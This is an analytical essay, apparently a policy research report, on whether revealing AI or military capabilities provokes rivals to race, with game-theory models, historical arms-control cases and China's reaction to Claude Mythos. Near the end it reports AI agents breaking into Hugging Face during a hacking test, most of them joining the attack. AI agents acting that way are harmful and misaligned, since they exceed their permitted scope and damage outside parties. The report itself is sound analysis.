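The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless, the claim in the paper's title, is weaker still. It comes from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, when players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were. That effect is barely significant if the regression includes the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that ignores these distinctions also links being ahead, if anything, with more Unsafe play.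 This is not surprising, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so habitual risk-takers tend to end up in the lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to open with Safe and then copy. The simulation shows that matching an opponent can be a successful strategy, but they fitted it to the same data and had to include a lot of random behaviour to make it fit.

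### From players to governments

The experiment is better evidence about matching than about displays of capability. Players always saw their opponent's choices, progress and risk, so nobody revealed a hidden capability. A direct test would show some players how far ahead the opponent was and hide it from others. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk and ran the three versions on different dates. They warn that the other patterns are associations and not proof of cause. If a computer played the opponent and chose its moves at random, researchers could measure the effect of one Unsafe move much more cleanly.

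The game also differs from an arms race in that a setback hurt only the winner, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a disaster harms both sides. The smallest possible lead always won the whole prize, which makes the game as decisive as a race can be. The players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or leave without losing their pay, and they risked a few pounds in a twenty-minute session with a stranger. Governments, by contrast, have years to respond, advisers who disagree and a history with the rival.

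The result suggests that matching can occur without old hatreds or lobbying by generals, since people who had never met did it for small sums of money. That fits the conflict game's case of strategic complements, but it doesn't show how often real rivals are in that case.

### When does harm make people more willing to fight?

Threats and attacks often seem to make the target less willing to give way, although in theory they should do the opposite because they make resistance more dangerous. The attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, turned the American public in favour of war. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call this effect provocation. They tested it with 1,761 Americans recruited online in February 2016. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over the right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea. Some read nothing more, while others also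 read about one of four incidents, assigned at random.

In one version, China deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Among people who read this version, 64 percent supported using force, if necessary, to defend American claims, compared with 40 percent of those who read about no incident. They were also more willing to accept at least a low risk of war (58 percent compared with 42) and some military deaths (38 percent compared with 27).

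The change might have happened because the shooting taught people something new about China's aims. To test this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote two versions of a story in which a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one several times. In one the planes nearly collided, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The outcomes differed only by luck, yet support for force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. Views of China's strength and intentions were about the same in both groups. The evidence was less clear on willingness to accept deaths or a risk of war, where the differences could be chance.

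In the last version, the pilot died in a storm on a routine flight, and support did not rise at all. People therefore seem to have been responding to harm the rival had caused, rather than to the loss alone. After the shooting or the collision, they gave more weight to punishing China and to honouring the dead pilot, and somewhat more to the country's reputation.

Dafoe and colleagues also told half the participants that experts considered the American forces superior for a conflict in the area, and told the other half that experts considered them inferior. The attack changed opinions six to ten times as much as this information did. They use the comparison only to show the size of the attack's effect, but it is their most useful result on capability revelations. Learning that a rival is stronger may do little to public opinion if the rival has not used its strength. The near miss result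 is consistent with this. Support for force was only six points higher than among participants who read about no incident, and with about 350 people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance.

These participants were ordinary people answering questions about an imaginary case, and they were asked about fighting, not about paying for weapons. But public anger can limit what leaders do. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence from China, including two survey experiments, that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation meet more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that calls a rival's display an insult may therefore make restraint harder for itself.

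*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) presents a model in which a state's signals make its target more determined, which can make the signals more credible. Provocation works as a costly signal because a bluffer has the most to lose from stirring up an opponent it does not want to fight.

### Do exercises provoke North Korea?

American and South Korean forces have held regular joint exercises since 1976. Researchers have studied these exercises closely because North Korea complains loudly about them and there is a good public record of its missile tests and threats, but the studies have reached opposite conclusions.

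*War Games* (D'Orazio, 2012) compared the dates of US-South Korean military exercises with a record of North Korean words and actions that software compiled from event reports, and found no systematic rise in hostility during or near the exercises. *DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises* (Cha, Lee and Lim, 2016) covered the spring exercises from 2005 to 2016 and later added the autumn ones. Cha said the data "really undercuts the argument" that the exercises stir up tension. *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?* (2018) also reports no significant correlation. According to Peace Science Digest, that study compared 88 North Korean provocations with 257 possible triggers between 2012 and 2016.

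Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) disagree in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*. Using new data, they found that North Korea systematically responds to exercises with aggression, either threats or actions such as missile and nuclear tests. It responds more strongly to exercises that threaten it more.

The disagreement may come partly from how researchers treat the exercises. If North Korea responds mainly to the few that look like practice for an invasion, averaging over all of them could hide the effect. This favours Bernhardt and Sukin, who graded the exercises by the threat they posed. But North Korea wants the exercises to stop, so it has a reason to act alarmed even when it isn't. Its missile tests are better evidence of alarm than its speeches, though it would also need some tests to develop missiles if there were no exercises.

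Exercises alone cannot explain the largest change in North Korean behaviour. Beyond Parallel, the CSIS project that published Cha's data, counts an average of 1.7 ballistic missile or nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 2008 and 9 a year from 2009 to 2016. The increase followed a stroke by the leader, Kim Jong-il. The regular exercises had been going on for more than thirty years by then.

Annual exercises are also a poor test of how revealing a capability affects a rival. North Korean officers expect the exercises and know roughly what they will involve, so in most years they learn little new.

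### Studies that compare many countries

*The causes and consequences of joint military exercises* (Bernhardt, 2020) compiles a list of more than 5,000 such exercises and shows that governments have held them more and more often since 1980. Studies of many countries can therefore draw on far more cases than studies of Korea alone.

Kuo and Blankenship (2022), in *Deterrence and Restraint*, examined pairs of states from 1973 to 2003. They first estimated what leads one state to start a conflict with another, and then whether joint military exercises made the conflict escalate. Exercises in general did not, and those between allies made escalation less likely. They argue that an alliance lets its members restrain one another, whereas a partner outside the alliance may feel emboldened. For example, Georgia, which was not a NATO member, took part in an exercise with several NATO countries a month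 before its war with Russia in August 2008. NATO's yearly exercise in Germany never led to fighting with the Soviet bloc.

The same question arises for troops stationed abroad. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a RAND report, uses statistical models to relate U.S. troop presence in a region to conflict between states, and analyzes deterrence during crises separately. Other RAND work concludes that forward forces can both deter and provoke. They can discourage an opportunist by showing that the United States is committed to its allies. This follows Jervis's distinction between greedy and fearful rivals.

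In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Benmelech studied total military spending. Higher spending reduced conflict, including conflict between pairs of states, but even sharp increases produced only modest gains in deterrence. Much of the effect was a reduction in civil conflict, which has little to do with a foreign rival's fear.

### Displays come when relations are already bad

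A government is more likely to fly bombers past a rival during a quarrel, when the rival is more likely to arm anyway. Comparing years with and without such displays therefore mixes the effect of the display with the effect of the quarrel. Dafoe and colleagues raise the same objection to historical examples of provocation.

Suppose researchers have records of 100 tense years and 100 calm ones. The rival starts a build-up in 40 percent of tense years and 10 percent of calm years, whether or not the government stages a display. If the government stages displays in 80 of the tense years and 20 of the calm ones, the rival will start a build-up in 34 percent of the years with a display and 16 percent of the years without one. Displays will seem to double the risk of a build-up only because the government stages more of them in tense years.

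The same bias can hide successful deterrence. Suppose instead that a display halves the chance of a build-up, to 20 percent in a tense year and 5 percent in a calm one. Build-ups will then follow 17 percent of the years with a display and 16 percent of the years without, so a simple comparison would find no effect.

The bias can also make displays look more effective than they are. A government that expects a display to backfire may decide against it, so the displays on record may be the ones most likely to work.

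Researchers have only partial remedies for this problem. They can compare years of similar tension, but tension is hard to measure, and officials may know of dangers that no data set records. They can study exercises scheduled long in advance, as in Korea, although the rival learns little from these. Or they can look for events decided by chance, as Dafoe and colleagues did with their imaginary collision. Weapons tests might offer a real example, because luck partly determines whether a new missile works. If rivals armed more after successful tests than after failures, the display itself would be the likely reason.

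### Few studies measure arming

Even a study that solved this problem would usually measure something other than a race. Kuo and Blankenship measure the escalation of conflict, Benmelech counts conflicts, and the Korean studies count hostile words and incidents. *Being There* uses annual data on American deployments to allies since the Second World War to measure whether deterrence succeeded. By such measures, the British response to the naval scare of 1909 would count as calm, because Britain ordered eight battleships but did not fight.

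Bernhardt and Sukin come closer to measuring a race, since the missile and nuclear tests in their data are also steps in building weapons. RAND has examined which hostile measures a competitor took after American deployments changed, and these could include new weapons. The AI experiment measures whether a rival speeds up, but only among volunteers.

Arming is difficult to measure because it is slow and often secret. A missile programme may take ten years, which makes it harder to date than a conflict. Few governments leave a record of their earlier plans as clear as Tirpitz's survey of 1905, and those that do seldom release it during the race.

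## Can reassurance keep a disclosure from provoking a race?

Reassurance can prevent or limit a race, but words alone are seldom enough. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to stop building battleships after the Americans offered to scrap ships they had half built. In 1963 an American pause in atmospheric nuclear tests helped produce a partial test ban. Similar talks between Britain and Germany in 1912 failed. A promise is convincing if a hostile government would be unlikely to make it or keep it, but a peaceful government often can't safely make such promises either.

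### A threat has to leave the rival a choice

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that every threat needs such an assurance, and that people who practise deterrence tend to forget this because the assurance usually goes without saying. The assurance matters most when both sides fear a surprise attack, because an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

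A government may reveal a new weapon to convince its rival that racing would be hopeless. This can fail if the rival expects the government to use the weapon against it anyway, because giving up the race would then gain it nothing. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, an article on coercion between states, describes the same problem with threats. Even a severe and believable threat can fail if the target doubts that complying will spare it.

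Some rivals can't be reassured. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* points out that coercion works only if the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. In the race models by Armstrong and colleagues, a state with an enmity of 1 considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, so no promise about how the rival will behave after winning can reassure it.

Schelling also separates deterrence from what he calls compellence, which means making a rival do something or stop doing it. Assurances are easier to give in deterrence, because they become more believable each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots. By contrast, a rival told to move back a mile has to worry that a demand for a second mile will follow. This matters for races because many rivals have a programme under way before they see the display. Asking them to halt it is compellence, and they have to give something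 up before they know whether the promise will be kept.

### What makes an assurance believable

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that two trustworthy states can convince each other that they are trustworthy if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Taking such a risk is then a costly signal of trustworthiness.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state staging a display is peaceful, and will refrain from racing only if it puts that chance above 60 percent. Peaceful states stage such a display 40 percent of the time and hostile ones 80 percent of the time. After seeing it, the rival's estimate falls to

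0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

so it races. Now suppose the state adds a costly step, such as opening its factories to inspectors, which 90 percent of peaceful states would take and only 20 percent of hostile ones. The estimate rises to

0.33 × 0.9 / (0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.2) = 0.69

and the rival holds back. If the state had only declared that it wanted peace, which both kinds would say, the estimate would have stayed at 0.33.

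The display doubles the strength of the reassurance required. The rival now needs to see a step that peaceful states are three times as likely to take as hostile ones, whereas one and a half times as likely would have been enough without the display. Failing to take the step would also do harm if the rival had been watching for it, because the rival's estimate that the state is peaceful would then fall to about 6 percent.

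Real governments have to guess these percentages. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on Cold War signals, Bowen (2021) notes that policymakers face an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information, some of it manipulated by the states that release it. Two officials who disagree about how often a hostile state would accept inspectors will draw different conclusions from the same inspection.

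### Starting small

Kydd proposes that states that deeply mistrust each other begin with something minor. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model as a two-round game in which both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or compete in each round. A peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it takes advantage of a cooperative opponent, 0 if both compete and −1 if its opponent takes advantage of it. A hostile player has the same payoffs except that it gets 2 for taking advantage and 1 for mutual cooperation, so it always prefers to take advantage. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by a number that sets the stakes relative to the second round.

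A hostile player will cooperate in the first round so that it can cheat in the second if the first is worth very little, and a peaceful player won't risk cooperating if the first is worth too much. Let t be the probability, below one half, that each player assigns to the other being peaceful. With these payoffs, the first round separates the two kinds of player if its stakes are between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t) times those of the second. When t is one third, as after the display in the example, the first round's stakes can be from two-thirds to twice those of the second. When t is one tenth, they have to be between 20 and 25 percent of the second round's stakes.

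Kydd emphasizes that some first step always works, however little the players trust each other. But the range of steps that work becomes very narrow when trust is low, so a government would have to choose almost exactly the right one without knowing how much the other side distrusted it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students at Purdue University, who played for small sums. The computer made each player peaceful or hostile, and told players nothing about their opponent's type except how likely it was to be peaceful. After the first round, players guessed their opponent's type and were paid for being right. The results supported the model's basic mechanism. Peaceful players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of peaceful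 players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

The players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, though. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two peaceful players should always have cooperated in the second round. Yet when the chance of a peaceful opponent was one in three, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at middling stakes. Kydd had argued that low trust need not prevent reassurance, but in the laboratory it often did. Students playing for at most a dollar or two a round are a poor substitute for ministers, but ministers have more to lose and don't know the odds that a rival is peaceful, which may make reassurance harder for them.

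### When the convincing step is too dangerous

Montgomery's practical objection is that a state usually can't show that it is peaceful without making itself more vulnerable to a rival that might not be. A step small enough to be safe is weak evidence of peaceful intent. The table extends the example to illustrate this. In each row, the rival's estimate starts at 0.33, its value after the display.

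| Step | Peaceful states that would take it | Hostile states that would take it | Rival's estimate after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and cheap | 95% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Costly to a hostile state only | 90% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Dangerous to both | 30% | 2% | 0.88 |

The dangerous step is the most convincing, but seven out of ten peaceful states won't take it, and their rivals will go on racing. Kydd's case for reassurance depends on finding steps like the one in the middle row of the table. Montgomery thinks such steps are rare, even when defence has a large advantage, because states then have to make large concessions to prove they are peaceful.

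How rare convincing reassurances are depends on how much a state can give up and still be safe. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised, without asking for anything in return, to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These cuts hurt the Soviet Union's ability to invade Western Europe far more than its ability to defend itself, because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A country without that margin of safety could hardly have done the same. Gorbachev also released political prisoners and allowed more Jews to emigrate, which raised Western trust and left the Soviet Union no weaker against an attack.

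Khrushchev's troop cuts were less persuasive. In January 1960 he announced that he would reduce the armed forces by 1.2 million men, about a third, and in the same speech he boasted of Soviet missiles. A government that relied on missiles would have wanted fewer soldiers whether its aims were peaceful or hostile, so the cut did little to show which aims it had. The boast also gave Americans a reason to discount the reassurance. Khrushchev stopped the reduction the following year, during the Berlin crisis.

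In the conflict game, reassurance makes the rival think the other side is less likely to build. That calms a fearful rival, but it can lead a greedy one to start a race.

### Haldane's visit and the naval holiday

By 1912 Britain had shown that it could outbuild Germany, and both governments had reasons to want a cheaper competition. Haldane went to Berlin in February with no authority to sign anything. He met the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, and then the kaiser and Tirpitz. The Germans had a new navy bill ready that added three battleships and many more sailors, and they wanted a British promise to stay neutral if Germany found itself at war.

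Each side offered something that a hostile government could also have offered. Tirpitz was willing to delay the extra ships but not to drop them, and a Germany that meant to challenge Britain later could easily have agreed to that. The British cabinet was willing to promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. A Britain planning a war could have signed that too, since governments seldom admit that their attacks are unprovoked.

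The neutrality promise would have been real evidence that Britain did not mean to join a war against Germany, because a Britain that did would have wanted to keep that option. But Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, feared that the promise would wreck the understandings with France and Russia and leave Britain alone if Germany defeated them. This is close to the last row of the table, which helps explain why Montgomery uses the naval race as one of his cases. Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy since the previous autumn, added to the tension while Haldane was still in Berlin by telling an audience in Glasgow that a navy was a necessity to Britain but more of a luxury to Germany.

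In March 1912 Churchill combined a threat with an offer, much as Schelling would later recommend. Britain would keep a lead of 60 percent in modern battleships over the existing German programme, and would build two ships for every one that Germany added. But if Germany built none in 1913, neither would Britain. He reckoned that Germany would then avoid building three ships and Britain five. He proposed this kind of "naval holiday" again in 1913.

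The kaiser answered through an intermediary that such arrangements were possible only between allies. German officials also objected that a year without orders would empty the shipyards. They had reason to be unimpressed by the offer itself, since the British lead would have barely changed if Britain had skipped five ships and Germany three. The offer was also poor evidence of goodwill, because a Britain that wanted to dominate the seas permanently would have welcomed the holiday as a sensible way to save money.

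Better evidence might not have changed the result. Tirpitz wanted a fleet to press Britain for concessions, and reassurance doesn't remove that motive. Bethmann was more willing to bargain, but he wanted British neutrality more than savings on ships. Germany eventually slowed its shipbuilding because the army needed the money.

### Hughes offers to scrap the ships

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the leading naval powers stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. He listed the ships by name, in a speech that most delegates had expected to be a formality. The United States would scrap 30, including 15 under construction that had already cost more than $330 million. Britain would scrap 19 and Japan 17.

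The United States had begun a huge building programme in 1916. If it finished the ships, its battle fleet would match or surpass Britain's, and Japan would fall far behind. Hughes used the programme as the threat and offered to destroy the ships if the others limited theirs. He also asked everyone to stop roughly where they were. Schelling remarks that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, whereas "Go back" raises the question of how far. Hughes avoided much of that argument by basing the ratios on existing strength, including partly built ships.

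Japan still disputed how to count tonnage. Its navy wanted 70 percent of American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept the lower figure if it had to. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, judged that Japan couldn't win a building contest with the United States. He agreed to 60 percent, but won a promise that the Americans and British would build no new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without them, an American fleet would have had great trouble fighting near Japan. In the conflict game, this lowered d, Japan's loss if it held back and the United States did not.

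The five-power treaty, which France and Italy also joined, followed in February 1922. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. The American navy scrapped most of its unfinished ships, but it completed two as battleships and turned two others into aircraft carriers. In 1924 it sank the battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters complete, in weapons tests.

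Hughes's offer to scrap American battleships was to some extent a costly reassurance, but the United States probably gave up less than it seemed to. Congress was tired of paying for the building programme and might never have finished it. The offer was also conditional on the other powers scrapping ships, so the United States never risked scrapping its own alone. The governments didn't need to trust one another much, because a battleship takes years to build on a slipway that any naval attaché can find. The other governments were short of money as well. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain was deep in debt from the war.

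The agreement held for about fourteen years. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until a 1930 treaty limited their number too. Reassurance had satisfied Katō, but many Japanese officers resented the 60 percent ratio from the beginning, and their faction gradually took over the navy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

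### Kennedy's pause in testing

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text in Moscow by 25 July.

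The United States gave up only a moderate amount by pausing, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could go on testing underground. The pause was still a risk. The Soviet Union had ended an earlier pause without much warning in September 1961 and carried out a long series of tests before the Americans were ready to follow. Kennedy also needed the votes of senators who remembered this and would not have easily forgiven him if he had been wrong about Khrushchev.

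Kennedy's promise not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing had the form that Schelling thinks easiest to believe. It asked the Soviet Union only to continue not testing in the atmosphere, and each month without a test confirmed it. Either side could check, since aircraft could collect the radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion outside the other's borders. The promise left out underground tests, which were harder to verify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. Negotiations for a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections each country would allow, with the Americans down to seven a year and the Soviets offering three.

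The speech can't have started the negotiations, because Kennedy announced in it that Khrushchev had already agreed to them. The Cuban crisis had badly frightened both leaders, and fallout worried the public in many countries. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, so an agreement with the West had become more useful to him. The speech and the pause most likely made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a partial ban that he had turned down the year before. According to the American negotiator Averell Harriman, Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt.

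The ban also did little to slow the wider competition. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet missile build-up that followed the Cuban crisis went ahead. Kennedy had reassured Khrushchev that the United States didn't want a war, but he had not offered to give up the American lead in missiles, which Soviet planners were trying to eliminate.

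### Paying the laggard in knowledge

The agreements of 1922 and 1963 required each side to give up the same kind of thing, whereas Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology in exchange for others from the leader.

In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI step by step. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which the model defines as a breakthrough that ends the race, rewarding the winner and penalising the loser in every later period. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. While the agreement holds, the leader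 is sure of winning, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

In the main example, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one. The bargain holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. These assumptions imply the following chances if both states raced:

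| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Would the bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | about 35% | No, because the laggard would rather race |
| 2 discoveries | about 24% | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | about 17% | No, because the leader would rather not share |

With other numbers, the workable range can be wider or may not exist. If the ordinary discoveries along the way are worth very little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even if the leader offers it nothing. If they are worth a great deal, both states race at any distance. In the example, the state that loses the race for the final breakthrough suffers a harm of 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager cut this to 1, the laggard was willing to give way at any distance, but no bargain was possible because the leader no longer cared enough about losing to share anything.

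Paying the laggard money to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, it falls further behind, until it can no longer threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal, or breaks it early. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which makes the leader's promise believable. Payments fail this way mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the final breakthrough is a long way off.

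Stafford and Trager also model secret cheating by either side. A laggard that hides its research can still be deterred if the breakthrough is far away, or if accidents are likely or severe enough to outweigh a small chance of winning. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed timetable instead. This arrangement is fragile because a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

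The model doesn't deal directly with disclosure, because both states know the size of the gap from the start. But it suggests that revealing a very large lead can undermine the reassurance that goes with it. Suppose a rival that believed it was one discovery behind learns from a display that it is four behind. It would now accept a sharing agreement that it would have refused before, but the leader has less to fear from a race and so less reason to share. A leader that wants such an agreement would do better to make it before its lead grows. The exception is a technology whose accidents do so much harm to everyone that the leader may go on sharing with even a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting.

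### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Several of them were on a 1958 American list of states that could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their agreement. The negotiations that followed produced the provisions on sharing peaceful technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

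This fits the middle row of the table fairly well. Some of the laggards were close enough to be worth compensating, and most were too far behind to expect much from a race. Security guarantees also mattered. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, which may have been worth more to them than reactors. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a trade at all. He argues that the United States didn't commit itself in 1968 to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it went on sharing technology with some that had not signed.

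Evidence is mixed on whether sharing civilian nuclear technology discourages weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Civilian nuclear knowledge overlaps with the knowledge needed to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and afterwards most suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments from the countries they helped.

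AI would make this harder. Stafford and Trager don't say how governments would measure a unit of AI knowledge, though they suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for. Nobody has yet identified an equally clear line between the AI research a leader could safely share and the research a laggard would have to give up.

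## How did China respond to Claude Mythos and the American calls to slow down?

Claude Mythos frightened Chinese officials, but there is little public sign that it sped up China's AI effort. Chinese companies were already trying to build comparable systems. The angriest Chinese reactions came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and continued limits on China's access to chips. Less than two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks. By late November they had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and reached a verbal understanding about military decisions, while the United States kept tightening its chip rules.

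### What the American companies showed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and said it would not offer it to the general public. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system. Because attackers could use such a tool to break into systems, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large American technology and security companies, so that they could fix their software first. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

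In early June Anthropic said it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company also wanted the world to have "the option" of pausing AI development, because people might lose control of systems that improve themselves. Critics described the warning as marketing. On 9 June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with safeguards.

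An unplanned revelation came in July during a test of hacking ability, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber danger. It began giving selected customers access two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities.

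Neither company offers its models in China. Chinese organisations could learn from the announcements what the models could do, but they had no official way to use them, even to check their own software.

### A model that China could not get

Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. The timing was awkward because Xi Jinping was preparing to visit Donald Trump and China had spent a year promoting cheap, open AI abroad.

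A few weeks later, on 12 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly made a similar point in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report, he cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. He said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also worried that hostile forces would use AI against China's political system and that foreign spies would use it to collect Chinese data.

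Chen had a professional reason to sound alarmed, since his ministry would probably receive the money and powers to counter such a threat. But the fear was reasonable. Mythos is an extreme case of Jervis's problem of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, because the same model can be used for both attack and defence. Anthropic's restrictions may have reduced the risk from criminals while making the model look more threatening in Beijing, because the organisations with access were mostly American and could strengthen their own systems first. Repairs to software used worldwide also protect Chinese users, but software that only Chinese organisations use got no such help.

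Xi's message was different in July, when he committed himself to open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speech was his most substantive on AI so far, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among the staff of a newsletter on Chinese technology. A few days earlier the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a strong model that anyone can download. The ChinaTalk writers asked whether Beijing could catch a Chinese model as capable as Mythos before its maker released it to everyone. They discussed three possible policies, which they called "Let It Rip", "China's Glasswing" and full nationalisation. Under the second, China would imitate Anthropic's caution, and the unveiling of Mythos would have spread a method of control as well as the news that such a model was possible.

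None of these officials announced a new programme, budget or schedule in response to Mythos, though Beijing may have kept one secret.

### The companies and Liu Shengyu

Chinese AI companies expanded after April. DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in building artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's June article *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds from a Chinese stock market listing on the same goal. The timing fits a response to Mythos, but the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to expand. More and more users were choosing their open models, and Zhipu's latest had come close to the best American ones.

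DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu explained on his blog why he was still taking part in the race. He specialises in kernels, the small programs that run calculations efficiently on chips. On 13 September, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model, he wrote that AI would probably match his work within six months to a year. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of the post. Liu reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would improve their models anyway and his career would end in the same way. He therefore had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

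This looks like the case in the conflict game where each side builds because it is sure the other will. But Liu was explaining his position as an employee. One engineer can't change what his competitors do, so he would gain nothing by holding back, while the government of a leading country could change its rival's plans that way, or at least hope to. Liu also wrote of "other companies" in general, which would include DeepSeek's Chinese competitors.

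Liu's second reason was more clearly about the United States. He thought everyone should have cheap access to the best AI and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI to "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". ChinaTalk condemns the comparison but thinks Liu saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. Most comments on the post supported him, and prominent Chinese media outlets, one of them state-owned, covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

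ChinaTalk argues that Chinese technologists were reacting mainly to the discovery that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Until recently, the technologists had believed that they shared commercial interests and hopes for technology with their American counterparts. At a conference in Seoul that summer, the writer explained Amodei's position to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years. Amodei prefers democracies to autocracies and expects AI to multiply national power, so he wants democracies to lead. The acquaintance could hardly believe that this was all of Amodei's reasoning.

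The article relies on blog posts and online comments, where angry people are more likely to speak up. But like the missile cases, it suggests that political statements can fuel a race by making a rival's capability more alarming. Khrushchev's threats over Berlin did this for his rockets, and Anthropic's political arguments may have done the same for Mythos among Chinese engineers, whatever the company intended.

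### What was under way already

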